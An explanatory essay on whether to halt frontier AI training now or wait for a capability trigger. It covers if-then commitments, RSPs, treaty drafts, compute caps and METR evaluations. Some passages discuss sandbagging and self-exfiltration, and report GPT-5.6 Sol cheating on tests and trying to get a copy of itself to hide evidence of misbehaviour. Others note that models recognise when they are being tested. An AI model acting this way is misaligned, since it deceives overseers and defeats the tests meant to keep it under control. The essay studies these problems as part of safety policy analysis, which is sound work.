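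The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably kept determined users from getting such advice. It would also have to store the weights where terrorists were highly unlikely to obtain them, because a thief could remove any restrictions the developer had built in. A developer that couldn't provide both protections should not even keep the model, which in practice means pausing when tests show that the line is near.

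The ideal test would give ordinary people the model, basic equipment and instructions to build a weapon, and compare them with a group that had only textbooks and a search engine. Nobody should run this experiment, so Karnofsky describes three substitutes:

- Participants could do laboratory work of similar difficulty with a harmless organism. This would be realistic but slow and expensive.
- A human expert could play the part of a future AI and advise participants by text message. Researchers would learn which steps people need help with, and could turn the conversations into quick automatic tests.
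- Testers could ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. This was the usual method in 2024.

A model that does badly on a quiz is unlikely to be much help in a laboratory, but one that does well may be no help there either. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) discusses Luca Righetti's proposal to begin by asking which test result would convince policymakers and the public that a pause was justified. His example is a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make bioweapons. The paper also discusses Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to provide positive evidence that a model is safe. If tests were inconclusive, Righetti's approach would let development continue, while Miotti and Wasil's would not.

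Karnofsky thinks if-then commitments can appeal both to people who expect dangerous capabilities soon and to people who never expect them, since the second group would only have to put up with some testing. But he concedes that nobody will ever be able to completely rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. He also warns against assuming that the tests would be ready if AI advanced very quickly. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that triggers written in 2020 would already have gone off.

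### Could the model do it, and would it try?

All these triggers depend on capability evaluations. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, contrasts them with safety evaluations in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Capability evaluations test whether a model could do something, such as copy itself to another computer, while safety evaluations test when it would actually try to do something, such as talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger thought that testers could measure capabilities reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to do reliable safety evaluations.

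For weak models this doesn't matter much, because a model that can't take over can't do so whatever it wants. Once a model might be able to, only a safety evaluation could justify continuing. Hubinger's plan tries to gain enough time to invent one:

1. AI companies promise to stop scaling when their models reach certain capabilities, and to resume only when they meet stated targets for safety and security. The promises openly leave a gap where the safety test for the most dangerous models should be.
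2. Governments turn the companies' promises into binding law for every developer.
3. Researchers learn to examine a model's internal workings well enough to rule out that it is only pretending to be aligned.
4. Governments make this examination compulsory. A developer whose model might be capable of takeover must pass it or stop scaling.

If researchers have not learned how to examine models by then, companies would have to stop and put their resources into learning how. This stop could last indefinitely, so at the highest level of danger Hubinger's plan looks rather like PauseAI's. METR's 2023 page also says that an RSP might commit a developer to pause indefinitely if a model could cause human extinction.

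Hubinger argues that people who want a pause presumably know what would end it, and should campaign to have that condition written into RSPs. He considers a complete stop unrealistic for now, but thinks even that could be written as an RSP with requirements nobody can meet. His argument covers only how a pause ends, while PauseAI disagrees with him mainly about how it starts. An RSP with PauseAI's release condition and a trigger that today's models already meet would be equivalent to PauseAI's demand.

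Hubinger presented the plan as one way things could go well, and did not expect it to happen by default. By early 2025, a commenter on the post thought its prospects had worsened, because Anthropic had still not set out its requirements for the level after next and durable American regulation looked unlikely to arrive in time. The commenter accepted that RSPs might be "pauses done right" if international regulation enforced them, but not if they were voluntary. Hubinger replied that government action had always been the second step of his plan.

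### Writing the trigger into a treaty

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional AI safety treaty, which would skip the stage of voluntary promises. Crossing the treaty's compute threshold would only bring a model under supervision, not trigger a pause. Existing rules usually use compute thresholds in this way. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements tend to choose lower figures, from 10^21 upwards. Their own treaty would leave the figure to AI safety institutes, the government bodies that Britain, the United States and several other countries have set up to test advanced models.

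Above the threshold, the institutes or other public bodies would test each model during development, at intervals the institutes approved. They would be able to examine its internal workings as well as its answers. Other auditors, possibly private, would check the developer's security, its procedures for managing risk and whether its staff took safety seriously. Cloud companies would have to identify their customers and report how much compute each one used.

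The institutes would have to be convinced that the model did not pose an unacceptable risk. If they decided that it did, development would have to pause. The paper's summary gives the institutes "authority to pause development", but under the detailed recommendations the institutes judge the risk and the states that have signed the treaty must make the developer stop. The paper sets no separate condition for ending the pause, so presumably the developer could resume once it had convinced the institutes that the risk was acceptable.

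The treaty would ideally apply to both military and commercial models, and the United States and China would both have to join. It makes no exception for an international research laboratory, although some other proposals would let such a laboratory train models that nobody else was allowed to train.

The treaty omits its most important number, the level of risk that counts as unacceptable. An earlier version in TIME, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* (2024), likewise left the institutes to decide when a model was too close to escaping human control. One reader thought it was clickbait to announce a solution but leave the institutes to work out its crucial details later. The objection is fair, but any figure diplomats fixed in advance would soon be out of date, and they would probably need years to agree on a new one.

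### Promises, laws and treaties

A company can adopt a trigger in months, and its engineers will find out which tests are practical. It can also change the trigger later. Anthropic's 2023 policy let the board approve changes after consulting a trust that helps oversee the company, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. METR and Karnofsky suggested that companies reserve the right to continue if less careful rivals were about to overtake them. METR wanted any company that used this exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe, though the company would still be racing its rivals.

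A national law would take the decision away from the company and apply to its domestic rivals as well. Hubinger thinks governments are good at dealing with industries where most firms have accepted a safety standard and a few ignore it. Karnofsky believes developers should face stricter rules than they would write for themselves, though in 2024 he thought it was too early for lawmakers to prescribe particular tests. Even a strict law would have little power over a company that trained its models abroad and did not need the country's customers.

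A treaty could cover those companies too, if enough states joined and could check on each other. Scholefield and colleagues think the easiest checks would use customs records and financial intelligence. Satellite monitoring of data centres would be harder, inspections harder still, and monitoring built into the chips hardest of all. But counting chips does not show what a model can do, and a safety institute may get deep access only to models developed in its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept each other's results. In 2025 China had no official national institute, only several organisations that did similar work, and the US government would have to trust their word that a Chinese model had not met the trigger.

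## How would an immediate halt to frontier training work, and when would it end?

An immediate halt needs no trigger condition, but it still needs a rule that tells developers which training runs to stop. In its October 2024 proposal, PauseAI would let nobody train a general AI system beyond any one of these limits unless "safety can be guaranteed":

- 10^12 parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that make up a model
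- 10^25 FLOP of training compute
- capabilities that people expect to exceed those of GPT-4

The capability limit depends on a forecast, made before training, of what a model will be able to do. PauseAI concedes in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that this is tricky, but the group wanted a limit that would also cover small models made dangerous by better data and methods.

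In February 2025, PauseAI changed its demand from a pause on systems "more powerful than GPT-4" to one on "the most powerful general AI systems". It also set a limit of 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, instead of comparing systems with GPT-4. GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent when it came out, so the new limit is easier to check but hardly any higher. PauseAI's limits would still cover any general model better than the best of early 2023, although the new wording could suggest that it wanted to stop only a few leading systems.

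### The treaty and its agency

PauseAI wants these limits in a treaty. In 2024 it hoped that national leaders would agree on one at a summit and that every UN member would sign it. By 2025 three AI summits had produced nothing legally binding, and PauseAI asked for a faster treaty process that would include the United States and China and that no single country could veto. It did not explain how this process would work. A treaty normally binds only the states that accept it, so a country that opposed the pause could refuse to join.

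PauseAI's *Theory of Change* describes another route, through the companies that make AI chips. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips developers use for training, TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML. PauseAI argues that if any of the three stopped work, the whole AI industry would pause. But the owners of chips already in data centres could go on training with them.

An international agency would enforce the treaty, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need its approval for any training run above a certain size. PauseAI's example is 1 billion parameters, a thousandth of the size at which the ban begins. A model that small can run on a phone, so the agency might spend much of its time approving harmless projects.

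Independent testers would check a model for dangerous capabilities, and its developers would then need separate approval to release it. PauseAI warns against relying on such tests alone. In a version of its proposal dated April 2026, PauseAI would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of a superhuman system even if it was safe. The coalition could object to the system's instructions or to the values its developers had given it. This is PauseAI's most specific account of democratic control, though the governments in such a coalition need not be democracies.

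To catch cheats, inspectors would track chips, visit data centres and chip factories, and look for unusual electricity use and payments. Governments would also encourage whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks a large training cluster would be hard to hide because it needs so much power and a purpose-built site. It wants countries that break the treaty to be punished, preferably with economic sanctions, but accepts that military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases.

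PauseAI does not define the "narrow" systems it would exempt, because a powerful image generator might, for example, learn to produce pictures of working code. It relies instead on nearly all narrow models being small. A medical model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would presumably not be exempt.

### What "now" would mean

GPT-4 was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By 2025 there were about 30 such models, according to MIRI's *Summary* of its draft agreement. A government that wanted to stop frontier training today could therefore freeze it at the current level, withdraw existing models, or cap new training at an earlier level.

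In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky considered a US ban on training runs larger than those behind the best models of the day. The ban would last until there was a convincing scientific way to limit the risks. He thought this would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first and nothing slowed progress in chips and algorithms. Companies could still train new models at the permitted size, and these would keep getting better.

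PauseAI would cap new training but leave existing models in place, whereas Stop AI wants governments to destroy them. Under PauseAI's cap, companies could not train successors to today's chatbots, or even retrain the same models from scratch. For some years, the most capable models would be the ones developers had finished before the halt.

PauseAI's text is unclear about improvements to those older models, so a treaty would have to specify how the limit applies to them. Suppose a company trained a model with 10^26 FLOP before the halt and now wants to spend another 10^24 on making it better at programming. If the limit covers all the compute that has gone into the model, the company can't train it any further, but if it covers each run separately, the company can keep improving the model for years.

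### Why the limit has to fall

A cap also needs regular revision. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of MIRI's draft, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. A limit that starts at 10^25 FLOP must fall at the same rate to keep blocking the same abilities:

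| Years after the halt begins | Limit needed to block the same abilities (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10^20 |

If governments left the limit at 10^25 FLOP, after five years a developer could legally train a model that would take 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP today.

After ten years the limit would be 1.7 × 10^20 operations. Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a single one running at half that speed would reach the limit in about four days. The trend may not last that long, and a halt would probably slow it, because researchers would have fewer large models to experiment on. But progress can also come suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two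 years of ordinary progress.

Better chips also make the problem worse by letting more people afford a given number of operations, although they don't change what a model can learn from those operations. PauseAI quotes Nora Belrose's calculation that developers will get 16 times as much computing for their money after a decade if the price-performance of GPUs keeps doubling every two and a half years.

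An open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asks for a procedure to lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. PauseAI has set no schedule for lowering the limit. It relies on its capability limit to catch efficient models, and suggests that governments consider restricting the publication of better training algorithms and the development of faster chips. In the 2026 version of its proposal, PauseAI compares this to restrictions on publishing dangerous research in biosecurity.

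### Building a pause button

A compute limit also requires a way to measure compute. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, reviewed the possible methods and combined them into what they call a Compute Pause Button. PauseAI's founder, Joep Meindertsma, is a co-author. The paper's example limits are 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster. A cluster running at that speed would reach the training limit in a little over a day.

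The paper rejects tests for dangerous capabilities as the main trigger, because testers cannot look for dangers that nobody has thought of. It proposes using broader capability tests to revise the compute limit. If a model matched an earlier model's performance with less compute, regulators would know that the old limit was now too high.

Offline licensing is the method most like a button. Each chip gets a licence for a certain number of operations and counts them. When the licence runs out, the chip shuts down or becomes very slow until its owner gets a new licence. The authority would normally renew licences automatically, but could pause training by refusing to renew them. It could deliver licences on physical media to chips with no internet connection. Al Ramiah and colleagues think manufacturers could add licensing to existing chips through a software update within a year. But an owner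 with enough resources might tamper with the software or forge a licence.

A compute limit on each chip would not cap the total for a training run, since ten thousand chips, each licensed for 10^21 operations, could together perform 10^25. One solution is to seal every AI chip in a tamper-proof box with a second processor that monitors it. The second processor would attach a receipt to each output the chip sent, and inspectors could add up the receipts to find the total compute used to train a model. Nobody has built these boxes at scale, and their designers expect the research to take several years.

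Regulators could also limit how many chips an owner can connect, or how quickly the chips exchange data. This would be quicker to set up, but researchers at Google DeepMind have since trained models across chips with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously required. Other methods in the paper include quotas for chip production, export controls, a global register of chips, and identity checks on cloud customers. Chips could also encrypt a finished model so that its developer couldn't release it without permission but could still use it internally.

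The methods available soonest are the easiest for a government or a rich company to defeat. A halt that began this year would have to depend mostly on inspectors, chip records and the threat of punishment.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Drafts of a treaty to halt AI development go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which borrowed from agreements on nuclear and chemical weapons. MIRI's November 2025 draft is much more detailed, and it is stricter than PauseAI's proposal.

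Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need permission and be monitored, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. According to MIRI, American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve a monitored run, and a technical body set up under the agreement could stop it partway through. The draft agreement also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, so a company with a powerful old model could not keep improving it in large steps.

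The lower limit would affect more than the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Nobody could train either model again under MIRI's draft. Both fall under PauseAI's compute limit, though they probably wouldn't pass its exam. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. MIRI calls many of its numbers a "best guess" in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

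Anyone who owned more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. In 2025 16 H100s cost about $500,000, and a well-funded university laboratory might have them. Running at half their peak speed, they would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and four years to reach 10^24. A laboratory could therefore secretly evade the permission rule, but would find it hard to break the ban. States would use their police and intelligence agencies to find the larger clusters that already exist, since each side would expect the other to hide chips.

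The draft would also have states control or prohibit research on methods that make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, on training across scattered computers, and on more efficient AI chips. Researchers could still work on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but argue that otherwise governments would eventually have to monitor people's home computers. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to check on through interviews and whistleblowers. Checking on researchers would still be harder than checking on data centres, because a researcher can work out a better training method with very little equipment.

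If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the facility.

| | PauseAI | Al Ramiah and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned training | Above 10^12 parameters, 10^25 FLOP or GPT-4's abilities, unless safety can be guaranteed | Above a limit set by regulators, for example 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training |
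| Training that needs permission | Above about 1 billion parameters | Any training that uses up a chip's licence | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| Controls on chips | Tracking and inspections; perhaps limits on faster chips | Licences, built-in caps, production quotas, export controls | Monitored facilities for more than 16 H100s; approval for sales |
| Who revises the limits | No procedure stated | Regulators, advised by experts | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto |

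The council that runs MIRI's agreement would initially have only two members, the United States and China, and would decide by unanimity. PauseAI wants a process that no single country can block. MIRI's version may be easier to negotiate, but a disagreement between the two governments could stop the council from acting.

### The missing release condition

PauseAI wants a halt of "indeterminate length". It says development should resume once there is a broad consensus that people know how to build frontier AI safely, but also that it should resume when "provably safe AI becomes possible". These conditions differ, because experts might reach a consensus long before anyone has a proof.

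The difference matters because some people fear that a pause would never end. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worries that AI could become taboo and humanity would lose its benefits for good. PauseAI answers that campaigners can prevent this by stating clearly when work should resume, though it has not quite done so itself. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett cites, among other examples, the 1958 halt to above-ground nuclear tests, which became a treaty in 1963. He thinks it unclear whether anyone will ever lift the ban, though few people would want to.

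Evan Hubinger complained in the debate over his October 2023 post that nobody really knew what should end a pause. He thought the six-month version at least had a definite length, but that nobody was willing to defend it. One reader offered to, noting that the Future of Life Institute had asked for at least six months. Hubinger asked how much longer the pause would last, and whether it would ever end. The reader conceded that the conditions for resuming might look much like a responsible scaling policy, but wanted training to stop until such policies were in place and widely accepted internationally.

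Other readers replied that nobody could yet write the release condition as a benchmark, and that this was a reason to stop. Tests cover only the problems that somebody has thought of. These readers argued that before continuing, developers also need strong evidence that no unforeseen problem will cause a catastrophe, and should wait until they can estimate that risk. One reader feared that demanding a measurable condition too early would lead people to choose whatever was easy to measure. Hubinger answered that any hopeful plan, including his own, had to assume a solution to some unsolved problem.

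His answer defends his plan but weakens his complaint. If nobody knows what would show that a very capable system is safe, a company with an RSP doesn't know when it could safely continue either. The lack of a benchmark is therefore a poor objection to an immediate halt, but also a weak argument for one unless today's training is already risky.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how a benchmark could mislead. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers in ten test cases, and none succeeded in all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. If a treaty had made passing the private test the condition for ending the halt, governments might have ended it because of a system that the public could defeat in days.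 Companies would also have a strong incentive to aim for passing the test rather than for what it was meant to show.

Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that stated criteria for ending the whole agreement, though most explain how a single country can leave. Finke then rated several possible triggers for relaxing a limit on AI training. A fixed period is easy to check but is a poor measure of the danger. Progress in safety research is the best measure, but governments would find it harder to agree on how much progress there had been. They could count accidents caused by AI, but a few years without accidents under a halt would not show that the next generation of models was safe, and somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could cause accidents on purpose.

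Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, misuse and severe disruption to society. If the member states could not accept them by the deadline, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which states committed to research on the ozone layer before they agreed on binding cuts. In Finke's version, the limits on AI would apply from the start. A country that wanted to resume training could refuse both the conditions and the extension, and developers who expected this could spend the five years preparing.

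Scher and colleagues expect that a halt might have to last for decades. They think five years might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. They suggest that states might want to see years of success in alignment research, and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, before lifting the halt. States might also require strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

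Either agreement could also collapse if a member left. Finke would let a country withdraw after four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a rival outside the agreement acquiring enough chips to catch up. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre has taken about four months. MIRI would require a year's notice, during which the departing country would have to help the others ensure it could not build superintelligence. A small country might accept this, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so.

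## Is it safer to stop now or to wait for a trigger?

Suppose that governments could have whichever pause they wanted and could enforce either one equally well. The choice would then come down to timing.

The anonymous laboratory researcher in the September 2023 debate made the fullest case for waiting. The researcher thought a conditional pause might remove a significant part of the risk, but doubted that an immediate, temporary one would be any better than releasing models and learning from the results. The researcher argued that a later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study and would probably last longer. It would also give society more practice with AI and leave a smaller overhang of chips and methods.

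### What waiting would gain

Researchers can study deception much better in a model that deceives people than in one that can't. In 2023 this was a serious reason to wait for a model more capable than GPT-4. Researchers now have far more to study. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

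A halt today would therefore set back safety research less than a halt in 2023 would have, at least if it left existing models in use, as PauseAI's proposal would. The argument for waiting still has some force. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, but METR worries that later models may learn to evade detection, and researchers might need those models to learn how to catch them. But researchers will always have something new to learn from the next generation, so this argument can't be used to decide when to stop.

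The researcher was much less confident that waiting would produce a longer pause. The idea was that stronger models would provide clearer evidence of danger, and people who had seen it would be willing to stop for longer. The events of 2026 support this only in part. After AI agents carried out several high-profile hacking attacks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary slowdown of frontier research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Donald Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Trump's support matters because a treaty would need his signature.

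A worse accident might persuade him, but it would be reckless to rely on an accident bad enough to frighten governments and mild enough to survive. Supporters of evaluations have a better answer. If a test in a sealed environment showed that a model could do something terrible, lawmakers would be warned without anyone being hurt. This works only if testers can detect the danger and show it to people outside the laboratory.

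Practice with deployment also helps less than the researcher expected. Watching people use a model reveals kinds of misuse and social harm that are hard to predict, but the public no longer uses the strongest models. In an 11-week investigation of Anthropic that ended in November, METR found that much of the company's recent acceleration came from unreleased models trained between July and October. Practice also teaches people only about failures they survive.

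### How large would the overhang be?

The researcher took the overhang objection partly from Belrose's *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. A developer that used all the accumulated improvements at once might skip several generations of models that people would otherwise have had time to study.

The two trends in the previous section give a rough idea of the size of the jump. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, and the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, then the same budget would go about 16 times as far after a two-year pause and about 970 times as far after five years. Almost all of this gain comes from better training methods. If a halt stopped progress in methods completely, five years of better chips would make the budget go only four times as far.

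Governments strong enough to maintain a pause could also end it gradually, raising the compute limit in steps and testing the models at each one, so that no developer could use the whole overhang at once. The overhang is dangerous mainly if a pause collapses, for example because a large country walks out. A conditional pause of the same length would build up much the same overhang and could collapse in the same way.

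The researcher expected a later pause to cause less trouble because progress would be slower by then, but so far progress has sped up. The Indian Express quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate. METR attributes most of this acceleration to AI itself, which now does much of the work of research assistants. If companies could keep using such models for research during a halt, new methods would probably accumulate faster than they would have in 2023, and faster still if the halt began next year. A treaty could restrict that research, as MIRI's draft does, but such restrictions are hard to enforce.

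### How a trigger could come too late

In the discussion under the post, the researcher named two ways a conditional pause could fail even if every company obeyed it. A model might copy itself out of the developer's control during training or testing, before anyone could shut it down. Or it might do badly on the tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The researcher thought either would be too hard even for a human in the model's position, and that there was a "negligible" chance a model could do either before it could pass 10 of the 12 tasks ARC Evals then had for testing autonomy.

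One reader was less sure, because he thought an AI reliable enough to be a great general assistant might be only a tiny step from being a great chief executive. If so, the world could look quite ordinary shortly before AI became dangerous, and a model could pass one test comfortably but be dangerous before the next. He did not think a model was particularly likely to leap past all the tests at once, though, and said he would probably be happy enough with a really well-designed conditional pause.

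He also worried that a test could work perfectly and still come too late. Suppose a model fails its test and regulators ban all training runs that use more than a fifth of its compute. Researchers at another laboratory, or hobbyists improving an already released model, may find a way to reach the same ability with less than that. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, a fivefold margin lasts about a year and a half. Governments would have to lower the limit before then, and better methods are much harder to monitor than chips.

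The researcher replied that a larger safety buffer would deal with this. Regulators could also keep testing the strongest models after the pause began, tighten the limit when methods improved, and withdraw any model that people had improved beyond the limit. Withdrawing models would require a ban on publishing their weights, since nobody can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. The researcher added that better methods would also undermine an immediate halt, and complained that the reader was looking for faults in one policy without checking whether the other shared them.

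The complaint was fair, and the reader accepted most of it. He still argued that an immediate halt has a bigger safety buffer, "as big as we can muster", and asked whether anyone could be sure that a test with a proper buffer would not already have been triggered. The answer depends on how suddenly abilities can appear and how well testers can predict them.

A commenter on Evan Hubinger's post pointed out that if the danger is misuse, testers must be as good at drawing out a model's abilities as users will be after its release. The commenter suggested having at least three auditors test each model and paying them according to how much ability they drew out. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, Hubinger argues that testers don't need to find every dangerous ability, because such abilities should rise together and a few good measurements would give warning of the rest. He wanted researchers to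 check this.

Later results suggest that models' abilities rise unevenly. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects the length of task that a model can manage to vary by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. A trigger that measured a slower-growing ability could go off only after a faster-growing one was well past the danger point.

### The price of one more generation

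The reader who offered to defend the Future of Life Institute's six-month pause agreed with Hubinger that the next generation of models was unlikely to be catastrophic. But he did not trust anyone's intuition, including his own, enough to put the chance of extinction below 1 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1 per cent chance means 80 million expected deaths.

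If a trigger would allow two more tenfold increases, the cost of waiting is the chance that either of them goes wrong before a test catches it, and the gain is whatever safety research learns in the meantime. As an illustration, suppose that a halt today would leave a 20 per cent chance of eventual catastrophe:

| Risk in each tenfold increase | Total risk while waiting | Waiting is safer if it cuts the later risk from 20% to below |
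|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| 5% | 9.8% | 11.4% |

The first row applies to someone who shares the researcher's confidence in the tests, and there almost any improvement in safety research justifies waiting. In the last row, the extra research would have to nearly halve the remaining danger to justify it. Nobody has measured any of these figures, but the risk in each increase depends heavily on whether a test would reveal the danger in time.

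### Can anyone tell when a model has crossed a threshold?

METR now reports a model's horizon as the length of task at which the model succeeds 50% of the time, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Most of the tasks involve software.

In May 2026, METR added a notice to its chart: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". The strongest models were succeeding at nearly every task in the suite. After METR (2026) enlarged the suite in January, it contained 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them, and the rest were estimates.

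METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated the model's attempts to cheat. Counting them as failures, METR's usual practice, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. A treaty with its trigger set at 40-hour tasks would have allowed training to continue under the first method and stopped it under the other two. METR considered none of these figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond its rivals, based partly on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend in AI. That is a reasonable way to assess a model, but a company that wanted to keep training could easily dispute it.

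Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test, or a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, is weaker evidence of safety than it used to be.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities useful for AI research are also "getting harder to measure". The models still do some things badly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Testers could build triggers on tasks like these, but people have to grade the answers, which takes longer and leaves more room for argument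 than running a program.

Anthropic has a threshold that doesn't use task lengths. Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the threshold is met when AI capabilities advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI doing the research, not just from more chips. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its investigation, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

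METR's estimate of 1.9 has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the policy's factor of two is well inside it. The estimate also compares Anthropic's progress with its own rate before October 2025, which may not be the baseline the policy requires. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier Anthropic had given the speed-up only as "at least" 1.5. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the work. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

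Outsiders can do little to settle the matter. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its investigators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. McCandlish defended the redactions by arguing that the details would help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but the public still has little of the clear evidence that was supposed to create the will to pause.

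METR also reviewed what Anthropic had written in August about the danger of AI automating its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it "plausible" that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed an early warning threshold, a finding published 16 weeks later. The reviewers also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. This supports the researcher's view that a trigger can go off late without disaster if it is set far enough below the danger point. It doesn't show whether Anthropic then did what its policy required.

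An immediate halt could begin without any of these measurements, since inspectors would only have to count chips and operations. Deciding when to end it would require the measurements, and a bad test could end the halt too soon. If the results were merely unclear, governments could keep the halt in place and delay the benefits of AI, whereas under most conditional schemes training would continue.

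A conditional scheme could avoid this by making the developer prove that its model is below the threshold, as METR's 2024 protocol does. If a treaty applied that rule today to a trigger of 40 hours, or to Anthropic's factor of two, the developers of the strongest models would probably have to stop. The case for waiting was reasonable in 2023, when tests could still show that the best models were well short of dangerous. On the evidence of 2026, stopping now looks safer, unless the buffer is large enough to cover the testers' uncertainty. With a buffer that large, the trigger would go off almost at once.

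### How early would negotiations have to begin?

All this assumes that a pause begins as soon as somebody decides on it. David Manheim, who argued with the researcher in the comments, pointed out that "near future" means something different to an engineer than to a treaty negotiator. Climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and even nuclear arms talks between two countries take years to start and another three or four to finish. Manheim expected fear of AI to speed things up, as the pandemic had sped up vaccines. He still thought governments had to begin immediately, because that would give them time to finish if the danger was far off, and they were already badly behind if it was close.

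The following illustration shows how much difference the delay could make. Assume that:

- the treaty should stop training when a model can do 40-hour tasks
- the length of task that the best models can do doubles every four months
- governments need two years to negotiate the treaty and bring it into force

Two years contain six doublings, which multiply the length of task the best models can do by 64. Negotiations must therefore begin when the best models can do only 38-minute tasks (40 hours divided by 64), which few governments would see as an emergency. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR added to its chart in April 2025, has a horizon of 60 minutes, so on these assumptions the talks should have begun before then. From 60 minutes, the best models would reach 40 hours in about 21 months, or around the end of 2026.

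The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. METR's doubling time is 196 days based on models since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table shows the task length at which talks would have to begin for the same 40-hour trigger.

| Task length doubles every | Treaty takes one year | Treaty takes two years | Treaty takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 11 hours | 3 hours | 14 minutes |
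| 131 days | 5.8 hours | 50 minutes | 1 minute |
| 4 months | 5 hours | 38 minutes | 35 seconds |
| 89 days | 2.3 hours | 8 minutes | 2 seconds |

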